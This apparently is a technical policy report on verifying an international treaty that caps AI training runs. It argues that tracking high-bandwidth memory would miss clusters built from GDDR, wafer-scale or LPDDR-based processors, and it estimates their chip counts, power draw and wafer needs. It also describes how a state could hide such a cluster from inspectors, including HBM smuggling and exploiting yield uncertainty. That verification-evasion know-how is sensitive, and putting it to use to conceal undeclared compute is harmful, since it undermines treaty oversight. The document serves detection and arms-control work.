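# Detecting AI Training Clusters Built Without High-Bandwidth Memory

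## Why tracking high-bandwidth memory would miss some training clusters

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of processors, networked to work on the same model. An international agreement to limit AI training would have to cap the size of these training runs, and the states that signed it would want a way to check one another's compliance. One obvious way is to track high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory, because nearly every large AI processor carries it and three companies make almost all of it. However, some processors work without HBM, and one family of these has already been used to train large language models. A state that relied on HBM records alone would miss a cluster built with such processors.

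*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the additions and multiplications that make up training) and supervise runs above 10²². Every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-center processor, which the draft puts at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

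An undeclared cluster is one above that threshold that its operator has not reported. A state could search for one using inspectors, company records and its national technical means, an arms-control term for satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and other ways of observing a country from outside. Scher and colleagues also include cyber operations and thermal imagery in the term.

### What HBM is and who makes it

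AI processors are often idle while they wait for data. Conventional memory chips (DRAM) are elsewhere on the circuit board and send data through fairly narrow channels. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies on a base die, runs vertical connections through the silicon, and places the stack right beside the processor in the same package. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that HBM moves data quickly because it has a great many wires, although each wire is not especially fast. More than 1,000 wires connect a single HBM3E stack to its processor. An ordinary circuit board has no room for wiring that dense, so the stack and processor sit on a finely wired base called an interposer.

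An H100 gets about 3 terabytes per second from its HBM. *Choosing The Right Memory Solution For AI Accelerators*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting Rambus's memory controllers, gives 128 gigabytes per second for one chip of GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, and 68 for one chip of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. At those rates, a designer would need about 24 GDDR7 chips or 44 LPDDR5X chips to match one H100, and would have to fit all their connections along the edge of a single die.

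Training also needs memory capacity. Besides the model's weights, the system must store the gradients (the corrections it computes at each step) and the optimizer state (running averages that steer those corrections). A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for all three, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 1.1 terabytes before it processes any text.

HBM is hard to make. The vertical connections require tools that ordinary DRAM lines lack, and more stacks fail as layers are added. If each layer bonds successfully 99 percent of the time, only about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks survive. Partly for these reasons, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Their main challenger is CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker that was producing second-generation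 HBM in early 2026. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese makers could supply enough HBM for about 600,000 H100-class chips in 2026, but calls the estimate highly uncertain.

Because so few companies make HBM, a monitor would have few places to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the usual tools for monitoring the AI chip supply chain. Firms would document every transfer and storage of components, and inspectors would watch the factories with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Applied to HBM, these tools would give a count of stacks, which is easy to convert into a count of processors. AI Frontiers does this conversion for China. Chinese firms reportedly stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor takes eight stacks, so the stockpile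 is enough for about 1.6 million processors.

### How the draft treaty leans on HBM

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would place chip production under monitoring. It lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fabrication first among the steps to monitor, ahead of logic chips (the silicon that does the computing), testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI chips from smartphone chips made in the same factories. In the notes to the article, Scher and colleagues say they think this would be easy, since current AI chips are "identifiable via their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity" and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. They also suggest HBM production as one of the first things to monitor. The treaty text on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a nearly identical note.

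Scher and colleagues call their description a snapshot, expect chip designs to change, and list other things to monitor, including the fabrication of logic dies. In their notes on definitions, they rank HBM below operations per second as a measure of what a chip can do for training. Consistent with that ranking, the legal threshold counts computing capacity or total accelerator memory, regardless of memory type. An undeclared cluster without HBM would therefore break the agreement like any other. But an inspector who tracks HBM shipments, or identifies AI chips by the HBM stacks beside them, would have no reason to look at such a cluster.

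### Processors that work without HBM

In August 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that all leading accelerators for generative AI used HBM, and that designs with other memory performed worse. (An accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI.) SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, had long been skeptical of the alternatives. By May 2026 it had changed its mind about one of them, after Nvidia struck a deal in December 2025 for the technology of Groq, which makes chips without HBM. But its new view concerned inference, the running of finished models. For a treaty that limits training, the narrower question is which of these designs have trained a large model.

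**On-chip memory.** Static memory (SRAM) sits on the processor die, among the circuits that do the arithmetic. It is far faster than HBM but takes much more silicon per bit, so a typical large processor holds only a few hundred megabytes. The American company Cerebras fits more by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras* that its current model, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. They put its usable computing rate at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second, which is just under 16 times that of an H100. The advertised rate is eight times higher because it assumes that the chip can skip seven multiplications in eight.

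Even 44 gigabytes is far too little for a terabyte of working data, so Cerebras keeps that data in DRAM outside the wafer and streams it in. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a paper on the order in which models should see their training data, describes how this works on Condor Galaxy 2, a supercomputer of 64 Cerebras CS-2 systems with one wafer each. MemoryX, a memory service, stores all the weights, gradients and optimizer state. SwarmX, a network, sends a copy of each layer's weights to every wafer. Each wafer processes a different share of the training data and returns its gradients. SwarmX adds the gradients together, and MemoryX then updates the weights. Buying the DRAM for this would attract little notice. The server that accompanies each newer CS-3 system for inference already has 6 terabytes of it.

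Xie and colleagues are discussing inference when they write that streaming large tensors on and off the WSE-3 is impossible. Only 150 gigabytes per second can enter or leave the wafer, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take almost a second to transfer. A chatbot that streamed its weights would need that long for every token (a word or piece of a word). In training, the delay matters much less because a wafer applies each layer's weights to thousands of tokens before it needs the next layer.

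There is good evidence that this works at scale. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras and Inception trained Arabic-English models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch. All of the training except GRPO, a reinforcement-learning stage near the end, ran on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, which have 64 CS-2 systems each. If the larger model saw each of the roughly 2.2 trillion training tokens once, the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token) gives about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is just below the size of run that Scher and colleagues would ban, and about 90 times the size at which they would start to supervise. It is also well short of the frontier, since they cite 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024.

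Most of the growth in wafer-scale computing is for inference, though. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the largest order, OpenAI's agreement to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras inference capacity through 2028. Lawful wafers will therefore become much more common, and the same product line can also train models. Groq's chips also hold the model in SRAM, but each has only about 500 megabytes, and they are sold for fast inference. The terabyte of training data from the example above would fill more than 2,000 of them, so Cerebras's training record should not count as evidence that Groq's chips can train models too.

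Graphics memory (GDDR) chips sit around the processor on an ordinary circuit board, with no interposer and no stacking. Gaming cards use them, as do some data-center cards, such as Nvidia's L40S. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists the L40S as a product for cloud graphics and low-power inference. Semiconductor Engineering recommends GDDR for inference and calls HBM the gold standard for training. This advice is for customers choosing the best tool, and doesn't cover what an operator might do if they couldn't buy HBM or wanted to stay out of the HBM records. The L40S has circuits for the same matrix arithmetic as Nvidia's training chips and 48 gigabytes of memory, so two dozen cards could together hold a terabyte. Training would be slower, and the cards would have to exchange a great deal of data. Vendors' recommendations are poor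 evidence on whether anyone has trained a large model this way, so that question remains open.

Low-power DRAM (LPDDR) offers even less bandwidth per chip but plenty of capacity, up to 64 gigabytes in a package. Semiconductor Engineering lists its use as inference on phones and laptops. It is also used in data centers, in Meta's first two in-house accelerators (MTIA), which Reuther and colleagues describe as focused on inference. Again, the documented use is inference, and whether this memory has been used for training remains an open question. The more worrying case is a chip that is not yet a product. A country that could manufacture large AI dies but lacked enough HBM for them could use commodity DRAM instead and accept that the dies would sit idle much of the time. China may be close to this position, since AI Frontiers expects its domestic HBM output to fall far short of demand. Whether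 this approach is worthwhile depends on how many more chips it takes and whether the country has enough spare dies and power.

A manufacturer can bond a layer of DRAM directly to the face of the processor, which gives many short connections without a separate stack or an interposer. Cerebras has shown a concept in which a whole wafer of DRAM sits on its wafer-sized processor. Xie and colleagues doubt its timeline and feasibility, because bonding two full wafers that then run hot raises hard mechanical problems. The Cerebras version is still a plan, so it has no training record to assess. It would matter to a treaty because the bonded DRAM would behave much like HBM without any HBM stack leaving an HBM factory. According to AI Frontiers, the American export controls of December 2024 do not target the equipment used for hybrid bonding, the key step in the process.

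### What an absence from the records means

Three separate claims about a cluster are easy to confuse: that it has no HBM, that it is missing from the HBM records, and that nobody can find it. Evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

A cluster's lack of HBM is not evidence that it is secret. Condor Galaxy has no HBM on its wafers, and its users publish papers that name it and give its size.

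A cluster that is missing from HBM records may still use HBM. A monitoring system that began at the factory gate after a treaty came into force would miss stacks that left years earlier, such as the stockpiled Samsung stacks. It could also miss smuggled HBM. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese firms reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors, so that the product looked compliant at the border and buyers in China could remove the HBM. SemiAnalysis believes this route has since closed, but the incentive remains. Older sales records, a thorough inventory of existing chips and better customs work could in principle close these gaps, but no improvement in HBM records would help detect a cluster that never used HBM.

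The claim that a cluster is hidden from every check is much stronger than the other two. A cluster without HBM still needs processors from an advanced chip factory, network equipment, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can already see some of this for Cerebras. Xie and colleagues track the orders for OpenAI through the number of wafers that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, processes each quarter. Dropping HBM removes only one trace, so an operator who wanted to hide a cluster would have to conceal all of these as well.

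### Four questions for every other kind of evidence

Each such trace is a possible detection layer, meaning one independent kind of evidence that could reveal an undeclared cluster. Four questions help to judge how much a layer is worth against a cluster without HBM:

1. Does the cluster need the thing observed?
2. Can an outsider observe it?
3. Can something else replace it?
4. What lawful activity looks the same?

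A layer has to do reasonably well on all four, because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. The operator of a secret cluster knows roughly what the monitors are watching and will design it accordingly. If the cluster can do without the item, perfect records of the item are useless. If the cluster needs it but a thousand small workshops can make it, the records will never be complete. If the item has a cheap substitute, the layer works only until the operator switches to it. And if hundreds of lawful buildings give the same signal, the monitors will get a long list of sites and no good way to choose which to inspect. Lawful facilities, purchases and chips that give the same signal as a secret cluster are called look-alikes.

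Most AI accelerators are designed around high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and will not run without it, but an operator can choose one that doesn't use it from the start. Cerebras has shown that at least one such alternative can train large models. Tracking HBM would miss clusters built this way, even though HBM is about as easy to observe as any component could be. Three makers dominate the market, and the memory is expensive, accounting for half the production cost of an AI chip. Other uses of HBM are a moderate problem for tracking. AMD put it on a gaming card in 2015, but AI now drives demand, so a large shipment of HBM stacks points fairly clearly to AI hardware. The shipment would not show that the hardware is for training, because the accelerators that serve finished models to the public use the same memory.

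## The size of an HBM-free cluster in chips and megawatts

The number of chips in a secret cluster and the power they draw depend on the size of the training run, how long the operator is willing to wait, and the type of processor. A monitor needs rough estimates of both before judging any other detection layer, because a method that finds clusters of 10,000 chips is of little use against an operator who needs only 500.

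The cluster needs enough chips to finish the training arithmetic on time, and enough to hold the model in memory while it trains. The minimum number of chips is the larger of these two counts.

### The compute limit

The compute limit is

N = C ÷ (P × u × T)

Here N is the number of processors, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the peak speed of one processor in operations per second, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Utilization, u, is the average share of its peak speed that a processor achieves over the run.

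Runs of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP cover most of the range that matters for a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which name a compute threshold. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Another would ban runs above 10²⁵, and the other two would require a license above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. Because N is proportional to C, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten times the chips and power of a run of 10²⁶.

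The H100 is a natural baseline. NVIDIA lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second "with sparsity" and half that without it, which gives the 989 trillion in the draft treaty. If a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with an assumed utilization of 40 percent for a well-run cluster, each H100 completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. The three runs therefore need about 290, 2,900 and 29,000 H100s.

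These counts are sensitive to the inputs. An operator who can wait 300 days needs only a third as many chips, while one whose chips run at 30 percent utilization needs a third more. Each count covers the whole run, however many buildings the chips are in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could join others in a large distributed run. Six such sites would be enough for the largest baseline run.

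An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the cluster also has to power its host servers, network and cooling. If all of this comes to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is again an assumption, the three baseline clusters draw about 0.4, 4 and 38 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would reduce the largest cluster's draw to 29 megawatts. With either figure, the 10²⁵ cluster draws well below the 10 megawatts at which they expect satellite searches to become unreliable.

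### The memory limit

The memory limit is

N = (weights + gradients + optimizer state + activations) ÷ memory per processor

with everything in bytes. Activations are intermediate results that a processor keeps while it works through a batch of text, because it needs them to compute the gradients. The other three terms together take the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Activations vary much more. An operator can shrink them by discarding most of them and computing them again later, which adds up to a third more arithmetic. A workable rough assumption is that they take as much memory as everything else combined.

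The limit also depends on model size, which training compute alone does not determine. A widely used rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, this makes training compute 120 times the square of the parameter count. The three runs would then train models of about 91 billion, 290 billion and 910 billion parameters, which need about 2.9, 9.2 and 29 terabytes of memory.

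An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the three runs need only about 37, 120 and 370 chips to provide enough memory. To provide enough compute, the smallest run needs 8 times as many chips and the largest needs 80 times as many. The gap widens because compute grows with the square of the model's size, while memory grows in proportion to it. On these assumptions, the two chip counts are equal at about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, close to the level at which Scher and colleagues would start to supervise training. For larger runs, memory capacity rarely determines how many GPUs an operator needs.

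Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they use only some of their weights for each token, so they need more memory for the same compute. Xie and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of 320 H100s before counting activations, slightly more than the compute limit for a run of 10²⁴. At 10²⁵, compute would again require far more chips than memory would.

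### Which peak speed to use

P should be the chip's dense speed, which assumes that it skips no multiplications. Manufacturers often advertise a sparse speed, which assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. An operator can't count on that in ordinary training, so using the sparse speed can make these counts badly wrong.

A chip's advertised speed also depends on the number format. *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), an NVIDIA data sheet for a graphics card, lists 4 petaflops (4 quadrillion operations per second) of AI performance. This is a speed for 4-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA's architecture paper for the workstation version of the card shows that it is also a sparse speed. The workstation version's dense 16-bit speed is about half a petaflop, an eighth of the advertised number and about half the speed of an H100. Anyone who compared the advertised number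 with an H100's dense 16-bit speed would mistakenly count the card as four H100s.

The error is similar for wafer-sized processors. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900000 core 125 petaflops wafer scale processor for AI* equated one WSE-3 with about 62 H100s, in effect dividing the advertised 125 petaflops by the H100's sparse speed of about 2 petaflops. The two sparse speeds aren't comparable because they assume different amounts of skipping. NVIDIA's is twice its dense speed, while Cerebras's is eight or ten times its dense speed. By dense speed, one wafer equals about 13 to 16 H100s.

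The speed figure a treaty uses could decide whether an operator has to declare a machine. By dense speed, a single WSE-3 falls just below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Dividing its advertised speed by the H100's dense speed would put it at 126. A treaty would therefore have to specify dense speed and a number format, or operators and inspectors could reach very different totals for the same hardware.

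Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed of both the H100 and the graphics card, so an operator who could train that way would need half as many of either. Xie and colleagues report the same peak speed for the WSE-3 with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so switching would not reduce the number of wafers needed. All the estimates below use dense 16-bit speeds.

Utilization is harder to estimate than peak speed. Reuther and colleagues compiled the announced peak speed and power of more than a hundred accelerators, but did not aim to measure how much of that speed each one reaches in training. Such measurements are scarce for large training runs without HBM. The estimates for clusters A and B therefore use a range from 20 percent to the baseline of 40 percent. Cluster C has a separate range based on the speed of its memory.

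### Cluster A: graphics cards

Example cluster A uses the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7. NVIDIA lists two workstation versions with the same 750-square-millimeter die. One performs 504 trillion dense operations per second at 600 watts. The other performs 439 trillion at 300 watts, so it is only 13 percent slower at half the power. The server version is configurable up to 600 watts, and its speed on ordinary arithmetic is between those of the workstation versions.

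At 40 percent utilization, cluster A would need 2.0 to 2.3 cards for every H100 in the baseline. The 600-watt card has much less total memory bandwidth than the H100, but it also performs fewer operations per second, so memory is less of an obstacle to reaching 40 percent than one might expect. The card moves 1,792 gigabytes per second to and from memory, or 3.6 bytes for every thousand operations at peak speed, compared with 3.4 for the H100.

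The cards are more likely to lose time waiting for data from one another. H100s in the same server exchange data over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA lists only a PCI Express Gen 5 connection for the RTX PRO 6000, and it rates that type of connection at 128 gigabytes per second on the H100. Training splits a model across many processors that must constantly exchange results, so a link about one-seventh as fast could leave the cards idle much of the time. Careful programming can hide some of the delay, but how much is uncertain.

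If utilization fell to 20 percent, cluster A would need up to 4.5 cards to replace each H100. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take between 5,700 and 13,000 cards, compared with 2,900 H100s. Memory capacity would not be a constraint, because about 100 cards could hold all the data the run needs in memory.

The power penalty is smaller. In the baseline, total power is 1.86 times the chip's own rating. The same factor gives about 1.1 kilowatts for the faster card and 0.56 for the slower one. A cluster for a run of 10²⁵ would draw between 3.7 and 13 megawatts, or 1.0 to 3.4 times the baseline. The lower end is probably optimistic, because host servers and network equipment don't use half as much power just because the cards do. The upper end is probably too high, since chips waiting for data draw less than their rated power. Still, an operator who chose the slower, 300-watt cards and used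 them well could double the number of chips without drawing much more power.

### Cluster B: wafer-sized processors

Cluster B uses the Cerebras CS-3, which contains a single WSE-3 wafer. Its dense speed is uncertain because Cerebras does not state it in the WSE's marketing materials, according to Xie and colleagues, who estimate 15.6 petaflops by assuming that the sparse speed is eight times the dense speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 petaflops dense and 250 sparse for each wafer in the newer CS-4. The CS-4 runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed, so the CS-3's dense speed would be 12.5 petaflops. Across these two estimates and the same range of utilization, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes between 190 and 460 wafers.

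The compute limit sets the number of wafers, which is 19 to 46 for the smallest run, and the memory limit determines how much ordinary DRAM the operator buys. Most of the working data sits in external DRAM, which Cerebras (2024) offers in capacities of 1.5 terabytes, 12 terabytes or 1.2 petabytes. The 44 gigabytes on each wafer need to hold only one layer's weights and the activations in use. In a model of 910 billion parameters with a hundred equal layers, one layer's weights take about 18 gigabytes. If the wafers had to hold all the working data, the smallest run would need about 66 of them.

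The connection between the wafer and that DRAM is a greater constraint. For each batch, the weights have to enter the wafer twice, once to process the text and once to compute the gradients, for a total of 4 bytes per parameter at 150 gigabytes per second. The wafer also does six operations per parameter for every token. To run at 40 percent of 15.6 petaflops, a wafer therefore needs about 28,000 tokens from each batch. A cluster of 190 wafers would need batches of about 5 million tokens, and the 1,900 wafers needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 50 million. Beyond some size, a larger batch does little more to speed up training. Utilization may therefore fall as the cluster grows, which is a reason to take the high end of the range more seriously for the largest run.

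The smallest run is comparable to the training of the larger Jais 2 model, which took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2. Each of these supercomputers has 64 wafers of the generation before the WSE-3, which Cerebras says is twice as fast. At 40 percent utilization, either supercomputer alone would have needed about two months. The utilization is an assumption, but the training run shows that a cluster B large enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP has already existed.

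Wafers do worst on power. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts a single CS-3 at 23 kilowatts, while the earlier SemiAnalysis article gives 25 for the wafer alone. The cluster must also power the memory and network servers around each wafer. Lockwood describes the network units as x86 servers, packed twelve to an enclosure. Xie and colleagues add that the CS-3 requires colder water than NVIDIA's liquid-cooled racks, so chillers will probably use more energy. A reasonable range for the total, including servers and cooling, is 30 kilowatts per wafer (23 plus 30 percent) to 46 (25 times the baseline factor of 1.86).

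On those assumptions, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP draws 6 to 21 megawatts, compared with 4 for the baseline. Even if the wafers match the H100s in utilization, they use about 1.5 to 2.8 times as much power. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* similarly found that the previous wafer was slower than the leading GPUs per watt and per unit of die area.

The CS-4 would halve the number of wafers a cluster needs but save little power. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that a rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 per wafer, and expect at best a slight gain in performance per watt. An inspector who counted wafers without checking the clock speed could therefore underestimate a cluster by half.

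The smallest version of cluster B would also be hard to tell from a lawful one by size alone. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that an operator needs around 20 systems to run DeepSeek V4 Pro at its full context length, and around 40 to serve 256 requests at once. That is about as many wafers as a training run of 10²⁴ operations would need.

### Cluster C: a large AI die with ordinary memory

Cluster C is hypothetical. Each chip has a die as fast as the H100's, at 989 trillion dense operations per second, with 16 packages of LPDDR5X instead of HBM. Sixteen is a guess at how many packages a designer could fit around the die. At 68 gigabytes per second each, they supply about 1.1 terabytes per second, a third of the H100's 3.35. Together they could hold up to a terabyte, so capacity is not a problem.

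The slower memory matters less when the chip does more operations for each byte it moves. Xie and colleagues' formula gives about n/3 operations per byte for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in a 16-bit format, if each matrix crosses the memory connection only once. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to run at full speed, so matrices with about 900 rows are enough. The chip in cluster C needs about 910 operations per byte, which requires matrices with about 2,700 rows.

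Large models mostly meet that threshold in training, because their weight matrices have many thousands of rows and each matrix is applied to thousands of tokens at once. In the best case, then, cluster C would match the baseline, but it would probably fall slightly short. The memory on the die is too small to hold large matrices whole, so the chip has to read some parts more than once. Training also includes steps with very little arithmetic per byte, such as updating the optimizer state, and these would run at about a third of their speed on an H100. In the worst case, every step would slow down that much, and utilization would fall from 40 percent to 13 percent.

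Cluster C would therefore need 1.0 to 3.1 times as many chips as the baseline, or 2,900 to 9,000 for a run of 10²⁵. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, its power rises by the same ratio, to between 4 and 12 megawatts. The high end again overstates the power, because a die stalled on memory draws less.

These numbers assume that the country can make a die as good as the H100's, but the country most likely to lack HBM may also lack access to the best chip factories. A die half as fast would double the number of chips needed, and would also double the megawatts if it drew the same power. Uncertainty about the die therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about the memory.

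### Whether leaving out HBM means more chips

Cluster A, which has no HBM, needs at least twice as many chips as a cluster with it, so monitors would find it more easily. Cluster C probably also needs more chips and would be easier to find, although the number of extra chips could be small if the die is good and the programmers are skilled.

If a chip means one processor, cluster B needs fewer chips than the baseline, with only 6 to 16 wafers for every hundred H100s. But it needs more silicon. Cerebras' *Prospectus* (2026) gives the WSE-3's area as 46,225 square millimeters. According to Xie and colleagues, chipmakers can't make an ordinary die larger than 858 square millimeters, so one wafer has at least as much silicon as 54 H100 dies. Since a wafer does the work of at most 16 H100s, cluster B needs at least 3.4 times as much processor silicon as the baseline. At the low end of speed and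 utilization, the ratio is about 8.5. The ratio is high partly because half of the WSE-3's area is memory, while an H100 keeps most of its memory in separate HBM dies that this comparison leaves out.

Cluster B would therefore look small to a monitor who counts processors but large to one who tracks silicon or electricity. For the other two clusters, processor count is usually at least as strong a signal as power.

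The table gives estimates for all three clusters, assuming 100-day runs at dense 16-bit speeds. The ranges combine the uncertainty in speed, utilization and power, so the highest chip count and the highest power do not always belong to the same machine.

| Cluster | Processor and dense speed | Utilization | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Processors, relative to baseline | Power, relative to baseline |
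|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | H100 with HBM, 0.99 petaflops | 40% | 290 chips; 0.4 MW | 2,900 chips; 4 MW | 29,000 chips; 38 MW | 1 | 1 |
| A | RTX PRO 6000 with GDDR7, 0.44–0.50 petaflops | 20–40% | 570–1,300 cards; 0.4–1.3 MW | 5,700–13,000 cards; 4–13 MW | 57,000–130,000 cards; 37–130 MW | 2.0–4.5 | 1.0–3.4 |
| B | CS-3 with on-chip SRAM, 12.5–15.6 petaflops | 20–40% | 19–46 wafers; 0.6–2.1 MW | 190–460 wafers; 6–21 MW | 1,900–4,600 wafers; 56–210 MW | 0.06–0.16 | 1.5–5.7 |
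| C (hypothetical) | H100-class die with LPDDR5X, 0.99 petaflops | 13–40% | 290–900 chips; 0.4–1.2 MW | 2,900–9,000 chips; 4–12 MW | 29,000–90,000 chips; 38–120 MW | 1.0–3.1 | 1.0–3.1 |

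## Counting logic wafers and the dies cut from them

An operator can choose among several kinds of memory, but every cluster needs logic dies to do the arithmetic. These dies are cut from silicon wafers, and only a few chip factories (fabs) can make fast dies. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nanometers, one of the newest manufacturing generations, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is several generations behind. If inspectors knew how many dies these companies had made and could find nearly all of them, the dies in a secret cluster would show up as a shortfall.

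This check matters more when a cluster has no HBM, because the operator may also be able to avoid the advanced packaging plants that mount HBM beside a processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 and a similar share of CoWoS, TSMC's form of this packaging, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies. A plant that does CoWoS is therefore mostly handling AI chips. The processors in clusters A and B don't need this packaging, so the main place to check for them is the fab, where most of the output has gone to products other than AI chips.

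### The wafer balance

A wafer balance compares the dies a fab made with the dies inspectors can account for. It starts with the number of wafers that enter production and subtracts the losses at each step.

The fab prints as many copies of a die as fit on each wafer. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, the usual approximation for the number of these candidate dies is

candidates = π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

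The number of complete dies on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus a correction for the incomplete dies around the edge. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 millimeters across. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so a wafer holds about 63 complete dies, including defective ones.

The yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the chance that a die of area S has none is e^(−DS). Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's AI chips gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so actual yields are often higher than this formula suggests.

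Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers of H100-sized dies and finishes 980 of them, producing 61,740 candidate dies. If 70 percent pass testing, about 43,200 go to a packaging plant. If 95 percent of those survive packaging, about 41,100 finished chips come out. Inspectors then find 36,000 chips in data centers and 4,000 in warehouses. That leaves about 1,100 chips unaccounted for, enough for cluster C to carry out a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

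An error of two percentage points in the yield is enough to double the remainder or eliminate it. If the true yield was 72 percent, about 2,200 chips are missing. If it was 68 percent, inspectors have found slightly more chips than the fab could have made.

### The example clusters in wafers

The table converts each cluster's chip count into wafers, assuming that 70 percent of dies made at TSMC work. For cluster C, the assumed yield ranges from 12 to 70 percent because its dies might come from SMIC. Each Cerebras wafer counts as one working processor because Cerebras builds in spare cores to work around defects.

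| Cluster | Working processors per wafer | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (H100) | 44 | 7 wafers | 66 | 660 |
| A (graphics cards) | 48 | 12–27 | 120–270 | 1,200–2,700 |
| B (wafer-sized processors) | 1 | 19–46 | 190–460 | 1,900–4,600 |
| C (large die, ordinary memory) | 8–44 | 7–120 | 66–1,200 | 660–12,000 |

These numbers are small next to what the fabs produce. Epoch AI's estimates give a rough minimum for the world's advanced logic output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. At one large die per chip and 44 working dies per wafer, those chips took about 100,000 wafers. If those wafers made up the four designers' entire 12 percent share, total output would be about 850,000 wafers a year, or 70,000 a month. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because many of Nvidia's chips have two large dies and the 12 percent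 also includes the other three designers' chips.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a conservative estimate for SMIC of 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, cluster A or B would take less than 1 percent of the world's monthly output of advanced wafers. Cluster C would take at most 2 percent of SMIC's monthly output. An operator could also collect the wafers gradually. Even the largest version of cluster C would need 12,000 wafers, which is less than 2 percent of what SMIC can make in a year.

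The number of wafers a fab started is also weak evidence of what it printed on them. SemiAnalysis calculates, according to The Decoder, that TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors without increasing its total number of wafers if it moved a quarter of the smartphone wafers on N3, its 3-nanometer process, to AI. AI already takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis projects 86 percent in 2027. At the newest fabs, the dies most easily confused with a secret cluster's will increasingly be lawful AI dies, which are harder to rule out than phone processors.

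### Why bulk totals cannot settle the matter

Inspectors' uncertainty about the yield can easily exceed the number of dies they are looking for. A fab that puts 10,000 wafers a month into H100-sized dies prints 630,000 candidate dies a month, so each percentage point of yield equals 6,300 dies. Cluster C needs 2,900 to 9,000 chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Over a year, a one-point error would amount to about 76,000 dies, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP unless the chips performed close to the worst case.

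Outsiders don't know yields to within one percentage point. Patel and colleagues call their yield estimates for SMIC conservative and think the company can very likely beat them. Yields also change from month to month as a fab gains experience.

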